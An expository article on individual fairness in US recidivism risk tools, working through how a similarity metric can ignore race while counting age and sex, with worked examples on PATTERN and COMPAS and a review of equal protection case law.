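# Individual fairness and the choice of similarity metric: leaving out race while including age and sex

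## Individual fairness and recidivism risk tools

Individual fairness requires a decision system to give similar decisions to people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) expressed this as a mathematical condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*. The condition depends on a similarity metric, a function that gives each pair of people a distance for a given task, and someone has to choose which facts about people go into it. That choice is contested in recidivism risk assessment, where US courts and prisons use models to estimate the chance that a defendant or prisoner will be arrested or convicted again.

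*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two defendants with similar records. Both face a violent charge below the level of a felony, and both have 15 earlier arrests. The first has one earlier conviction and the second has two. An AI model rates the first "low-risk" and the second "high-risk" for a violent rearrest before trial. One extra conviction seems a weak reason for putting them in opposite classes. The first defendant is Black and the second is white, which raises the question of whether race could make the different ratings fair. The same question could be asked about sex if the first were a woman and the second a man, or about age if the first were 45 and the second 20. Someone who immediately rejects race as a justification may be less sure about rejecting sex, and even less sure about age,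 since younger people commit more violence on average.

### The Lipschitz condition

The framework starts with a set of people and a set of outcomes. For a simple risk tool the outcomes are just "low risk" and "high risk". A decision system M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes and then draws one at random. (A tool that always puts the same person in the same class is the special case where that class has probability 1.) The similarity metric d gives each pair a distance d(x, y), here between 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues ask little of it formally: no distance is negative, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and everyone is at distance zero from themselves. The system is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

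D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means that the treatment of two people may differ by no more than the people do. D measures how far apart two distributions are. The simplest choice is statistical distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes, which is D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over the outcomes a. With only two outcomes, it equals the absolute difference between the two probabilities of "high risk".

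Suppose the metric puts the two defendants at distance 0.1, because only one conviction separates them. If the system gives the first a 30% chance of the high-risk label, the second's chance must be between 20% and 40%. At 40%, the statistical distance is ½(|0.3 − 0.4| + |0.7 − 0.6|) = 0.1, exactly the limit. At 50%, it is 0.2, and the system fails the test for this pair. The model in the example gives the first defendant the high-risk label with probability 0 and the second with probability 1. The statistical distance is therefore 1, and the model passes for this pair only if the metric puts the two defendants at the maximum distance.

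Any tool with a fixed cutoff can put two people with almost the same record in different classes. One way around this is to test the score instead of the class. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives a common general form of the condition, in which the distance between two predictions may be at most L times the distance between the two people, for some constant L. If the distance between predictions is the plain difference in scores, two similar people can score 0.39 and 0.41 without violating the condition. But Nguyen and colleagues set the high-risk cutoff of their own model at roughly 0.40, which would put these two people in opposite classes. Dwork and colleagues point out that under the original, stricter version, if a randomised outcome satisfies the condition, so does anything computed from it, including a class. Testing only plain score differences does not guarantee this for the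 class.

(They also offer a second measure of D, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. Under statistical distance, a 1% and an 11% chance of detention are exactly as far apart as a 40% and a 50% chance. Under the ratio measure the first gap is about 2.4 and the second about 0.2.)

### Who minimises what, and who sets the metric

The condition leaves the purpose of the system open. The party that wants the classification, which Dwork and colleagues call the vendor, brings a loss function L(x, a): the cost, to the vendor, of giving person x outcome a. It then looks for the system with the lowest expected loss among all those that are fair:

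minimise the average of L(x, a) over people x and outcomes a drawn from M(x),
subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

With either measure of D this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

Suppose an agency loses 1 if the first of the two defendants gets the high-risk label and 1 if the second gets the low-risk label. If their chances of getting the high-risk label are p and q, the agency's expected total loss is p + (1 − q). At distance 0.1, q can exceed p by at most 0.1, so the lowest possible loss is 0.9. At distance 0.6 it is 0.4, and with no fairness condition it is zero. Each increase in the distance lets the agency reduce its loss further, which is a good reason not to let it choose the metric.

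Some fair system exists under any metric, because treating everyone the same, whether by detaining or releasing them all, satisfies the condition. The condition limits how differently a system may treat people, but not how harshly it treats them all. Different systems can also satisfy the condition under the same metric. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one advertiser wants customers with good credit and another wants customers with poor credit, and both can use the same metric of creditworthiness.

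"Fairness Through Awareness" (Dwork et al., 2012) describes a similarity metric that would be public and open to continual refinement, typically imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. Ideally, the metric would capture the truth about who is similar to whom for the task; otherwise, it would be society's best current approximation. The paper describes justifying the availability of such a metric as among the most challenging parts of the proposal.

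No regulator seems to have set a similarity metric for risk tools. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, a legal study by the same team, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched US constitutional law, case law, statutes and regulations. They found support for individual fairness in how courts read the Constitution, but no statute or regulation that puts it into practice. Researchers have mostly chosen the metric themselves, and in *Towards Fair Predictions* the user still has to specify it.

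### What a risk tool takes in and puts out

Risk assessment in criminal justice is nearly a century old. In its 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, the U.S. Department of Justice concluded from the available data that every state appears to use some form of it, though use varies considerably by locality. Before trial, risk assessment tools estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, and judges use these estimates when deciding on release, conditions, bail or detention. At sentencing, the tools estimate the chance of reoffending. Prisons and probation agencies also use the tools to classify people and decide how closely to supervise them.

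According to *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), recidivism risk tools usually use administrative records, such as prior arrests, charges, convictions, age and supervision history, plus a few behavioural indicators. They output a risk score or a class. Officially the tools only advise a human decision-maker, but Warren and colleagues rate them as high-risk because their outputs often shape the decision. The best-known tool is COMPAS, from Northpointe (now Equivant), which scores recidivism risk from 1 to 10 (*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, 2025). COMPAS is proprietary, so it is hard to check how it weighs its inputs.

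The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), is easier to follow because the government publishes its scoring guide. The guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists fifteen items, including current age, criminal history, past violence, education, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. Race is not one of them. Men and women have separate scales, with one scale for any recidivism and another for violent recidivism for each sex. The total score places a person in one of four risk levels: minimum, low, medium or high.

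Take a prisoner with seven to nine criminal history points, a high school degree, two completed work programmes and zero points on every other item except age. On the scales for general recidivism the guide gives these totals:

| Age | Man | Woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 55 (high) | 44 (medium) |
| 45 | 34 (low) | 26 (low) |

The totals for men and women come from different scales, so only the levels can be compared across a row. This man is high risk at 25 and low risk at 45 with no other change in his record, and a woman of 25 with the same record is one level below him at that age. Prisoners with eligible offences can earn ten days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk on both the general and the violent scale can earn five more. The man is low on both scales at 45, so he can qualify for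 the extra days at that age but not at 25.

### Model inputs and metric inputs

Age is a model input to PATTERN, meaning that the tool uses it to produce the score. A metric input is a fact that the fairness test uses to determine who is similar to whom. Most of the dispute over race, sex and age depends on distinguishing model inputs from metric inputs.

The two men in the table show why. If an auditor's metric counts criminal history, education and programmes but leaves out age, the distance between the men is zero, so the condition requires identical treatment and PATTERN fails. If the metric also counts age, and gives twenty years enough weight, the same two scores pass, although the tool has not changed. A tool that did not use age would pass both audits for this pair, because the condition only limits how differently people may be treated. A metric that counts age therefore permits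 different treatment of the young and the old but does not require it.

Dwork and colleagues note that an auditor can test a system against data the system never sees, so a metric could also, in principle, count race when the tool has no access to it. In their legal study, Nguyen and colleagues accordingly distinguish whether the model should exclude a feature from whether the similarity function should ignore it, and their survey experiment also asked about model inputs separately.

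Race, sex and age are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts their use in decisions. The oldest response is fairness through blindness, which withholds the attribute from the decision system. Its weakness is proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected attribute. Dwork and colleagues cite a study in which the sexual preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook helped to predict his own, so deleting his stated preference would do little to hide it. ZIP code is a familiar proxy for race. Unlike blindness, a similarity metric can stop the tool from using a proxy. If two defendants with the same record but different ZIP codes are at distance zero, the tool may not use ZIP code to separate them, however well it predicts race or rearrest. This works only for proxies that the metric leaves out, and a metric for recidivism can hardly leave out the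 criminal record.

Individual fairness also differs from statistical parity, which requires equal distributions of outcomes across groups, such as the same share of Black and white defendants in the high-risk class. An agency could equalize these shares by ranking white defendants on their records and picking Black defendants at random. This would satisfy parity, but a Black defendant with a nearly clean record could be classed as high-risk. Dwork and colleagues use similar examples to argue that parity alone is not enough. Individual fairness does not guarantee parity either, since the gap it allows between two groups depends on how far apart the metric places them.

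Researchers starting from the COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica have made different choices about race, age and sex. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* assumes that race, sex and age should have no direct effect on the score. Its test is causal and uses no similarity metric. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) asks annotators which pairs of defendants a risk tool should treat similarly, and shows them cards that list each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race. The study's designers, rather than the annotators, therefore decided that the fitted metric would include age and sex and exclude race.

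In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues argued openly for that same choice, concluding that the similarity metric for US recidivism risk tools should consider age and sex but ignore race. They drew on their experiment and on legal and policy arguments, including that US courts demand a stronger justification for classifying people by race than by age or sex. We still need to work out what properties a metric must have to include age and sex while leaving out race, and whether it should do so.

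## What leaving out race and including age and sex require of the metric

Suppose each defendant's file lists race, age, sex and criminal record. If the metric leaves out race and includes age and sex, the distance between two defendants depends only on their age, sex and record. Two defendants who differ only in race are therefore at distance zero, and the tool must treat them the same. But the choice of attributes puts almost no limit on how differently the tool may treat defendants who differ in age or sex until someone also chooses how much weight each attribute gets.

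### People who differ only in race

Nguyen and colleagues imagine two defendants with the same criminal history, the same sex and the same age. One is Black and gets the label "high risk". The other is white and gets "low risk". A metric that ignores race puts them at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition becomes

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ 0.

Statistical distance is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The tool must therefore give both defendants exactly the same chance of the high-risk label.

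In mathematics, a metric gives distance zero only between a point and itself, while a pseudometric may also give distance zero between two different points. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, points out that individual fairness strictly speaking uses pseudometrics, because Dwork and colleagues allow two different people to be at distance zero. Any similarity metric that ignores a recorded attribute must be a pseudometric, because two people who differ only in that attribute are at distance zero.

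Dwork and colleagues do not require the metric to satisfy the triangle inequality, which states that the direct distance from x to z is never longer than the route through a third person y: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). But their proofs rely on it, as Fleisher (2021) notes in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, and most later research assumes it. If the inequality holds, changing a defendant's race cannot change the distance to anyone else. Suppose x and y differ only in race, so that d(x, y) = 0, and let z be anyone else. The inequality then gives d(x, z) ≤ d(y, z), and swapping x and y gives the reverse, so the two distances are equal.

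Without the triangle inequality, a distance function could give zero to people who differ only in race but still add something for race when their records differ too. The added distance would not let a tool use race. Say z is white with one conviction, x is white with two and y is Black with two, and the function gives 0.10 for x and z but 0.30 for y and z. Because x and y differ only in race, the tool must give them the same chance of the high-risk label. x's chance can differ from z's by at most 0.10, so y's chance can't differ from z's by more than that either.

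A tool that passes can therefore base its scores only on age, sex and record. It may rate men as riskier than women, but the difference must be the same for Black and white defendants of the same age and record. Any fall in the score with age must also be the same for both races.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, start from this requirement as the simplest version of individual fairness, in which any two people whose data differ only in a protected attribute get the same output. They consider it the best substitute for fairness through blindness when the system is opaque, because an auditor can check it from inputs and outputs without seeing the code. They also show why the other attributes must stay fixed during the check. Their example has 680 training cases that match on everything except two protected attributes. If we call these race and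 sex, the outcome occurs for 90% of both Black men and white women, but for only 75% of both white men and Black women. Because of the sizes of the four groups, the rate is about 79% for each race and each sex. A system that reproduced these rates would pass a check on race that left sex unspecified, and a check on sex that left race unspecified. It would fail under a metric that ignores race and includes sex, because a Black man and a white man are at distance zero but their chances of the outcome differ by 0.15.

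In practice, the data may contain no two people at distance zero. Dwork and colleagues define their condition over real individuals, not over every possible description of a person. If a Black defendant's nearest white counterpart in the data is at distance 0.03, a tool could still use race to separate their results by 0.03 without violating the condition. An auditor can test for this with invented people, by taking a real file, changing only the race and running the tool again. The auditor should also change everything else the metric leaves out, such as the ZIP code. COMPAS would pass the race test because it does not take race as an input, but a tool that used ZIP codes could fail when the ZIP code is changed too.

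### Weights for age and sex

"Include age and sex" is not yet a metric. Someone has to decide how much distance a year of age adds, and how much a difference in sex adds. A simple version is

d(x, y) = 0.01 × (difference in age, in years) + 0.10 × (1 if the sexes differ, otherwise 0) + (distance between the records),

with any total above 1 counted as 1. The figures 0.01 and 0.10 are invented for illustration. If the first person in a pair has a 40% chance of the high-risk label, the metric sets these limits for a second person with the same record:

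| How the two people differ | Distance | Permitted chance for the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race only | 0 | 40% |
| Sex only | 0.10 | 30% to 50% |
| Age only (20 and 45) | 0.25 | 15% to 65% |
| Age (20 and 45) and sex | 0.35 | 5% to 75% |
| Age (20 and 45), sex and race | 0.35 | 5% to 75% |

The last two rows are the same because race adds nothing, whatever else differs.

The weight given to an attribute matters at least as much as the decision to include it. A weight of 0 on sex is the same as leaving it out, while a weight of 1 removes every limit on how differently a tool may treat a man and a woman, since statistical distance can never exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues argue for including age and sex but don't propose a weight for either, so their conclusion fits almost any weight between 0 and 1.

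One of their examples suggests a rough size for the weight on age. They say that giving different risk scores to an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old, all else equal, is not necessarily evidence of unfairness. At a weight of 0.01 per year, these two people's chances of being labeled high risk may differ by up to 0.60. Allowing a tool that always labels one of them high risk and the other low risk would require a distance of 1, and so a weight of at least 1/60, or about 0.017 per year. At that weight, the chances for a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old of the same sex with the same record could differ by up to about 0.42.

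Age also has to enter by degree. Räz considers the discrete metric, which gives distance 0 to two people with the same features and distance 1 to any two people with different features. If the features are detailed enough to identify each person, every possible system satisfies the condition, so the condition is empty. An exact date of birth comes close to identifying people in this way, especially together with a criminal record. Coarse age groups avoid this but cause another problem. If all that counts is whether two people belong to the same group, and one group ends at 22, then a 22-year-old is as far from a 23-year-old as from an 80-year-old. Counting years avoids both problems. (Researchers can also estimate the weights from people's judgments about which defendants are alike.)

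### An upper limit on different treatment

Raising a weight makes some distances larger and none smaller, so every tool that passed before still passes, and some that failed now pass. In general, if one metric gives every pair at least as large a distance as another metric does, any tool that is fair under the smaller distances is also fair under the larger ones.

Individual fairness cannot require a tool to use age, however much weight the metric gives to age. Nguyen and colleagues build this into their logical version of individual fairness, which treats different outcomes for two highly similar people as unfair but does not apply to people who are not similar. So a 60-year-old who gets the same score as a 20-year-old with the same record has no grounds for complaint under this condition, no matter how strong the evidence that risk falls with age. Such a complaint would need an inverse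 condition that sets a minimum difference in treatment for people who differ.

This also means that including an attribute in the metric protects people less than leaving it out. Under the weights above, a woman is guaranteed only that her chance of the high-risk label will be within 0.10 of the chance of a man with the same age and record. If the metric left out sex, the two chances would have to be equal. The weights also don't require a tool to take account of women's lower average rate of violence.

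### Adding and averaging

The example metric adds up the differences. An equally natural choice is to scale each difference to between 0 and 1 and take the average, which has quite different effects.

Suppose two men of the same age have records that are 0.20 apart. If the metric counts only the record, their chances of getting the high-risk label may differ by at most 0.20. Adding terms for age and sex doesn't change this limit, because both terms are zero for this pair. Averaging the three features with equal weight lowers it to (0 + 0 + 0.20)/3, or about 0.067. A tool that gives one man a 30% chance of the label and the other a 45% chance would then exceed the limit, though it meets the limit of 0.20. Including age and sex in an average therefore tightens the limit for people of the same age and sex.

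Even when an average gives features equal weights, the designer's choice of scale affects how much each one counts. If age is scaled over 100 years, a 25-year gap adds 0.25/3, or about 0.08, to the average, while a difference in sex adds 1/3, four times as much.

Removing race from an average tightens the limit between people of different races, as intended, but it also loosens the limit between people of the same race. Suppose the metric at first averages over race, age, sex and record. Two men of the same age with records 0.20 apart are at distance 0.05 if they are of the same race and 0.30 if they are not. If the designer removes race and averages over the other three features, both distances become 0.067, a large drop for men of different races and a slight rise for men of the same race.

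An average is a sum divided by the number of features, so the designer can undo the general tightening with the constant L from the looser form of the Lipschitz condition. With three features, L = 3 restores the sum. Anyone who compares a metric that includes age with one that doesn't should therefore check whether the overall scale has also changed.

The choice between adding and averaging affects one of Nguyen and colleagues' arguments for including age. Adults in the United States have a constitutional right to a jury trial, but in *McKeiver v. Pennsylvania* (1971) the Supreme Court declined to extend it to juvenile defendants. In *In re Mitchell P.* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed juvenile courts to use an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony, which the state's adult criminal courts forbid. Nguyen and colleagues infer that an older juvenile and a young adult close in age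 may have very different criminal records because they faced different standards of proof. A metric based only on the record would place them far apart, so a tool could give them very different scores without violating individual fairness. They argue that the metric should include age for this reason.

Suppose the two are the same sex, a year apart in age, and have records 0.20 apart. If the metric adds the differences, including age increases their distance from 0.20 to 0.21, so the test becomes less likely to catch the unequal scores. If the metric averages them, the distance falls to (0.01 + 0 + 0.20)/3 = 0.07, so the test becomes more likely to catch the unequal scores, as the argument requires. But the average also gives 0.07 for two people of the same sex and nearly the same age whose records differ by 0.20 because one of them actually committed more crimes.

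The argument can also work with added terms if the auditor uses a different test. Nguyen and colleagues describe an audit that first picks out highly similar pairs and then compares their outcomes. Suppose the auditor always picks the closest 1% of pairs. Adding age lowers the ranking of pairs with large age gaps, so the juvenile and the young adult may move into the closest 1% even though the distance between them has grown slightly. A more direct solution would be to correct the record, for instance by giving less weight to a conviction from a court with a lower standard of proof. The metric would then use age, or at least the type of court, to interpret the record and would not need a separate term for age.

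### No direction

A metric gives the same distance from x to y as from y to x, and statistical distance is symmetric too. The condition therefore limits how differently two people are treated, but not which of them is treated better.

If each year of age difference adds 0.01 to the distance, a tool may give a 20-year-old a 35% chance of the high-risk label and a 45-year-old with the same record a 10% chance. It may also do the opposite, which would be hard to defend because younger people are more likely to commit violence. Both versions meet the condition because the distance between the two people is the same. Räz similarly notes that a tool can reverse the order of scores and still meet the condition, as long as people who are close together stay close together.

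On age, Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that younger people are more violent, which would support a higher risk score for them, and evidence that some judges are more lenient with younger offenders, which would support milder treatment. A symmetric metric allows either without distinguishing between them.

A regulator who wanted to let age favour only the younger person could replace the single limit with two. For people with the same sex and record, the younger person's chance could exceed the older person's by at most 0.01 for each year between their ages, and the older person's chance could not exceed the younger person's at all. Both limits are linear inequalities, so the optimisation problem remains a linear program. But the distance function is no longer symmetric, so it is not a metric or even a pseudometric, and results that assume symmetry may no longer hold.

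### Age cutoffs

Laws usually handle age with a cutoff, such as the birthday from which people may drive or vote. A metric in which distance grows gradually with the difference in age does not allow such a cutoff, because two people who differ only by a day in age must be treated almost alike.

The conflict is older than individual fairness. Since Aristotle, philosophers and lawyers have held that like cases should be treated alike. In 2018, Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan put this maxim into mathematical form, using a distance metric to measure how alike two cases are. In this form, according to Fleisher's summary of their argument, the maxim forbids sharp age limits such as the driving age. The abstract of the working paper, *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Johnson, 2018), calls the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious". The version published under the same title (Johnson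 and Jordan, 2025) concludes that, contrary to some critics, the maxim is not vacuous, and that it decides far more cases than we would want.

Suppose, for example, that a risk tool adds 0.10 to the risk of everyone under 25 and makes no other use of age. Under the weight of 0.01 per year, two people with the same sex and record must be at least ten years apart before their chances may differ by 0.10. The tool therefore fails for a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old, whose chances may differ by only 0.01, and for a 20-year-old and a 29-year-old, whose chances may differ by only 0.09. A larger weight narrows the range of pairs that fail but can't eliminate it, because some people born a day apart will always fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

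The designer can repair the tool by spreading out the change so that the addition falls continuously from 0.10 at age 20 to zero at age 30, at 0.01 per year. Alternatively, the regulator can put the cutoff into the metric by adding 0.10 to the distance whenever one person is under 25 and the other is not. This is still a valid pseudometric, and the original tool then passes. But the regulator would then have to argue that a 25th birthday matters in itself for the risk of reoffending, which would be hard. An 18th birthday would be easier to defend, since it can change which court hears a case.

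Even if the tool has no cutoff in its use of age, a cutoff in the final score can separate people of almost the same age, just as it can separate people with almost the same record. Suppose the score of a man with a given record falls steadily from 0.50 at age 20 to 0.25 at age 45, which is the 0.01 per year that the metric permits. If the high-risk cutoff is 0.40, which the score reaches at age 30, two such men born a day apart can get opposite labels around their 30th birthdays.

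Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that a fixed yes-or-no rule must break the condition that similar people be treated similarly, unless it gives everyone the same answer. However large a constant multiplies the distance, some two people on opposite sides of the boundary will be close enough to break the condition. The proof assumes that the features form a continuous space. Convictions come in whole numbers, so a metric could in principle make the distance for one extra conviction large enough to justify opposite labels. But age is continuous, so if a smooth score depends on age and a cutoff turns the score into a label, some people of almost the same age will get opposite labels.

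Wu and colleagues also describe a solution, which is to draw the cutoff at random. The agency picks one number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and labels everyone whose score is at least that number as high risk. Two people with scores of 0.39 and 0.41 get different labels only if the number falls between their scores, which has a probability of 2%. In general, the probability of different labels equals the difference in scores, so the labels are exactly as fair as the scores. The disadvantage is that everyone's label depends on the same draw. In the extreme case where all defendants have a score of 0.40, there is a 40% chance that the agency labels all of them high risk and a 60% chance that it labels none of them high risk. Wu and colleagues construct another method that makes the number of high-risk labels vary less and is only slightly less fair.

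A court is very unlikely to accept a risk class that depends on a lottery, and once the agency has drawn the number, that number is an ordinary cutoff. An auditor will probably apply the fairness condition to the scores and accept that the classes violate it near the boundaries.

### The racial gap that age can bring back

Under a metric that ignores race, Black and white defendants of the same age, sex and record must have the same chance of the high-risk label. The average chance can still differ between the two groups, because they may contain different proportions of young people, of men or of people with long records. Dwork and colleagues worked out how large this difference can be.

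Let S and T describe the make-up of the two groups, so that S(x) is the share of the first group made up of people of type x, and T(x) is the same for the second. Now imagine turning the first group into the second by moving people from one type to another. Moving a share h(x, y) of the group from type x to type y costs h(x, y) times the distance d(x, y). The Earthmover distance is the lowest total cost:

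d_EM(S, T) = minimum of Σ h(x, y) d(x, y),

where no share is negative, the shares leaving each type x add up to S(x), and the shares arriving at each type y add up to T(y). The name comes from the picture of reshaping one pile of earth into another with as little carrying as possible.

By the theorem, if no distance exceeds 1 and D is statistical distance, the largest difference in average outcomes that any fair system can produce between the two groups is exactly d_EM(S, T). A fair system can therefore violate statistical parity by up to this amount, but no more.

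One half of the theorem follows from pairing each member of the first group with a member of the second so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This average is the Earthmover distance. The Lipschitz condition limits the difference in treatment within each pair to the distance between the two people, so the difference between the group averages cannot be larger than the Earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues use the duality theory of linear programming to prove the other half, that some fair system reaches this limit. The argument requires the triangle inequality but does not require different people to be at a positive distance, so it also covers a metric that ignores race.

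Suppose two racial groups have members who all share the same sex and record. Group A is 60% young and 40% old, and group B is 40% young and 60% old. The young and old members are 30 years apart, which at 0.01 per year is a distance of 0.30. Because race adds no distance, we can match 40% of group A, all young, with the young members of group B, and another 40%, all old, with old members of group B, at distance zero. The remaining 20% of group A are young, and their matches in group B are old. The average distance between matched people is therefore 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.

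A tool reaches this limit if it gives every young person a 50% chance of the high-risk label and every old person a 20% chance. The average chance is then

group A: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.38,
group B: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32.

Out of 1,000 people in each group, the tool would on average label 380 people in group A and 320 in group B as high risk. If the metric ignored age as well, the distance between any two people in the example would be zero, and the two averages would have to be equal. Including age can therefore allow a racial gap even when the system treats no two people differently because of race.

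Leaving out race still makes a difference. If the metric added 0.10 for a difference in race, every matched pair from the two groups would be 0.10 farther apart, and the limit would rise from 0.06 to 0.16. A tool could then also rate members of group A as riskier than members of group B of the same age, which the race-blind metric rules out.

Differences in record can also allow a gap between the groups. Suppose that 50% of group A but only 30% of group B have a long record, that long and short records are 0.40 apart, and that age and record are unrelated within each group. The records alone then allow a gap of up to 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, even if the metric ignores age. Including age raises the limit to 0.14. Including sex would have the same effect if one group had a larger share of men.

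A fixed cutoff can make the gap between the groups larger than the theorem allows, because the labels no longer satisfy the condition. In the example, every young person scores 0.50 and every old person scores 0.20, so a cutoff of 0.40 labels all the young people high risk and none of the old people. The tool therefore labels 60% of group A and 40% of group B high risk, a gap of 0.20, while the groups' average scores differ by 0.06.

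The example partly resembles real data on people who received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) reports that the African-Americans in this data were younger on average than the Caucasians, and that the chance of a new charge within two years fell with age. A tool that uses age accurately would therefore tend to give African-Americans higher scores, even if the two groups' records did not differ. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) cites a 2020 study that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. It also cites a 2021 study that did find racial bias, in a simpler model trained to imitate the COMPAS scores. If the 2020 finding is right, COMPAS might do well under a metric that ignores race and counts age and record, even though its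 scores could still differ considerably between racial groups.

In their legal study, Nguyen and colleagues consider whether someone who wants the metric to ignore race should also want equal risk levels across races. They reason that a person who thinks race is a poor guide to violence should expect risk not to depend on race. They describe this implication as normative, not mathematical. It can fail mathematically because, even if race itself has nothing to do with risk, a tool that uses age will give different average risks to two racial groups with different ages.

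A regulator could limit the gap by reducing the weight on age. In the example, group A is six years younger on average, so a weight of 0.01 per year limits the gap to 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. To hold the gap to 0.02, the regulator would have to reduce the weight to about 0.0033 per year. The chances of a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same sex and record could then differ by at most 0.10, down from 0.30, and the tool would have to ignore much of the relationship between age and reoffending.

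## The constitutional case for leaving out race and including age and sex

The Lipschitz condition works with any similarity metric, so it can't determine which attributes should get a weight of zero. Nguyen and colleagues look for part of the answer in US constitutional law. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and the Supreme Court reads the Fifth Amendment as limiting the federal government in a similar way. These limits apply to courts, prisons and probation agencies even when they buy a risk tool from a private company. Judges have long treated equal protection as a rule about treating similar people alike. They accept age as a ground for different treatment more readily than sex, and sex more readily than race. The argument is that a metric for government risk tools should follow the same order.

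### Who is "similarly situated"

In their legal study, Nguyen and colleagues trace the rule to *Royster Guano Co. v. Virginia* (1920), a U.S. Supreme Court tax case. A fertilizer company had earned about $260,000 in Virginia and $270,000 in other states, and Virginia taxed both amounts. The state would have exempted the company's outside income if it had done no business in Virginia. The Court struck down the tax because a classification must rest on a difference with "a fair and substantial relation to the object of the legislation", so that the law treats alike everyone who is "similarly circumstanced".

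Nguyen and colleagues attribute the more familiar phrase "similarly situated" to this case, but the phrase comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc* (1985), which cites *Plyler v. Doe* (1982). The older sentence suits their purpose better because it makes similarity depend on what the law is for, much as Dwork and colleagues make it depend on the task.

Justice Brandeis, dissenting in the tax case, accepted that a state may not classify arbitrarily, but he could think of a good reason for this classification. If taxed, companies with no business in Virginia could easily reincorporate elsewhere, and the state would lose their fees. Although the justices agreed on the rule, they disagreed about which difference mattered, as people do when they choose a similarity metric.

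*Cleburne* comes closer to an individual fairness audit. A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities, and then refused it. Boarding houses, fraternity houses and nursing homes in the same zone did not need one. The Court accepted that the intended residents differed from other people, but considered the difference "largely irrelevant" unless the home would threaten the city's legitimate interests in a way that the permitted buildings would not. It then reviewed the city's reasons. One was that the site was on a flood plain, but a nursing home there would face the same flood risk. The trial court had found that the city would have allowed an identical home for residents without disabilities, which is the same kind of comparison an auditor makes by changing only the race in a defendant's file.

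Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the phrase in criminal cases. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who allege racially selective prosecution must show that "similarly situated individuals of a different race were not prosecuted". No defendant could meet this requirement if a difference in race could itself make two people dissimilar, so *Armstrong* directly supports a comparison that ignores race. In *Dobbert v. Florida* (1977), by contrast, the decisive difference was procedural. Florida had commuted the death sentences of prisoners sentenced before *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), which invalidated death penalty laws of the time. The Court held that Dobbert was not similarly situated to those prisoners because Florida had neither tried nor sentenced him before *Furman*.

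From these cases, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that courts have interpreted equal protection as promoting both individual and group fairness. (The sentence they quote from *Cleburne* to link the two, about "two individuals or groups", comes from a separate opinion, not the majority's.) The reading is reasonable, but the legal rule is much looser than the Lipschitz condition. Judges make a yes-or-no decision about whether two people are similarly situated. They don't measure how different the people are or require the difference in treatment to be in proportion. A risk tool can also violate the Lipschitz condition without discriminatory intent, whereas a claimant who challenges a rule that doesn't mention race must prove such intent. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal effects alone do not violate equal protection.

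### The levels of scrutiny

Almost every law puts people into classes, and courts could not function if they demanded a strong justification for each one. They therefore apply different levels of scrutiny, depending on what the government classifies by:

| Attribute | Level of scrutiny | What the classification must do | Leading case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Strict | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it | *McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964) |
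| Sex | Intermediate | Be substantially related to an important interest | *Craig v. Boren* (1976) |
| Age | Rational basis | Be rationally related to a legitimate interest | *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976) |

In *McLaughlin*, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law against unmarried interracial couples living together. In *Murgia*, it upheld a Massachusetts law that made state police officers retire at 50. Nguyen and colleagues instead cite *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) for race, in which the Court called racial restrictions "immediately suspect". It's an awkward choice, because the Court still upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and it disowned the decision in 2018.

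The U.S. Supreme Court explained the ranking in *Cleburne*. Race is "so seldom relevant" to any legitimate aim that the Court presumes laws based on it reflect prejudice, which legislatures are unlikely to correct soon. Laws that distinguish between the sexes very likely reflect outdated ideas about what men and women can do. Older people have not faced a comparable history of deliberate unequal treatment. When a group's characteristics are relevant to a legitimate state aim, judges should be reluctant to second-guess the legislature.

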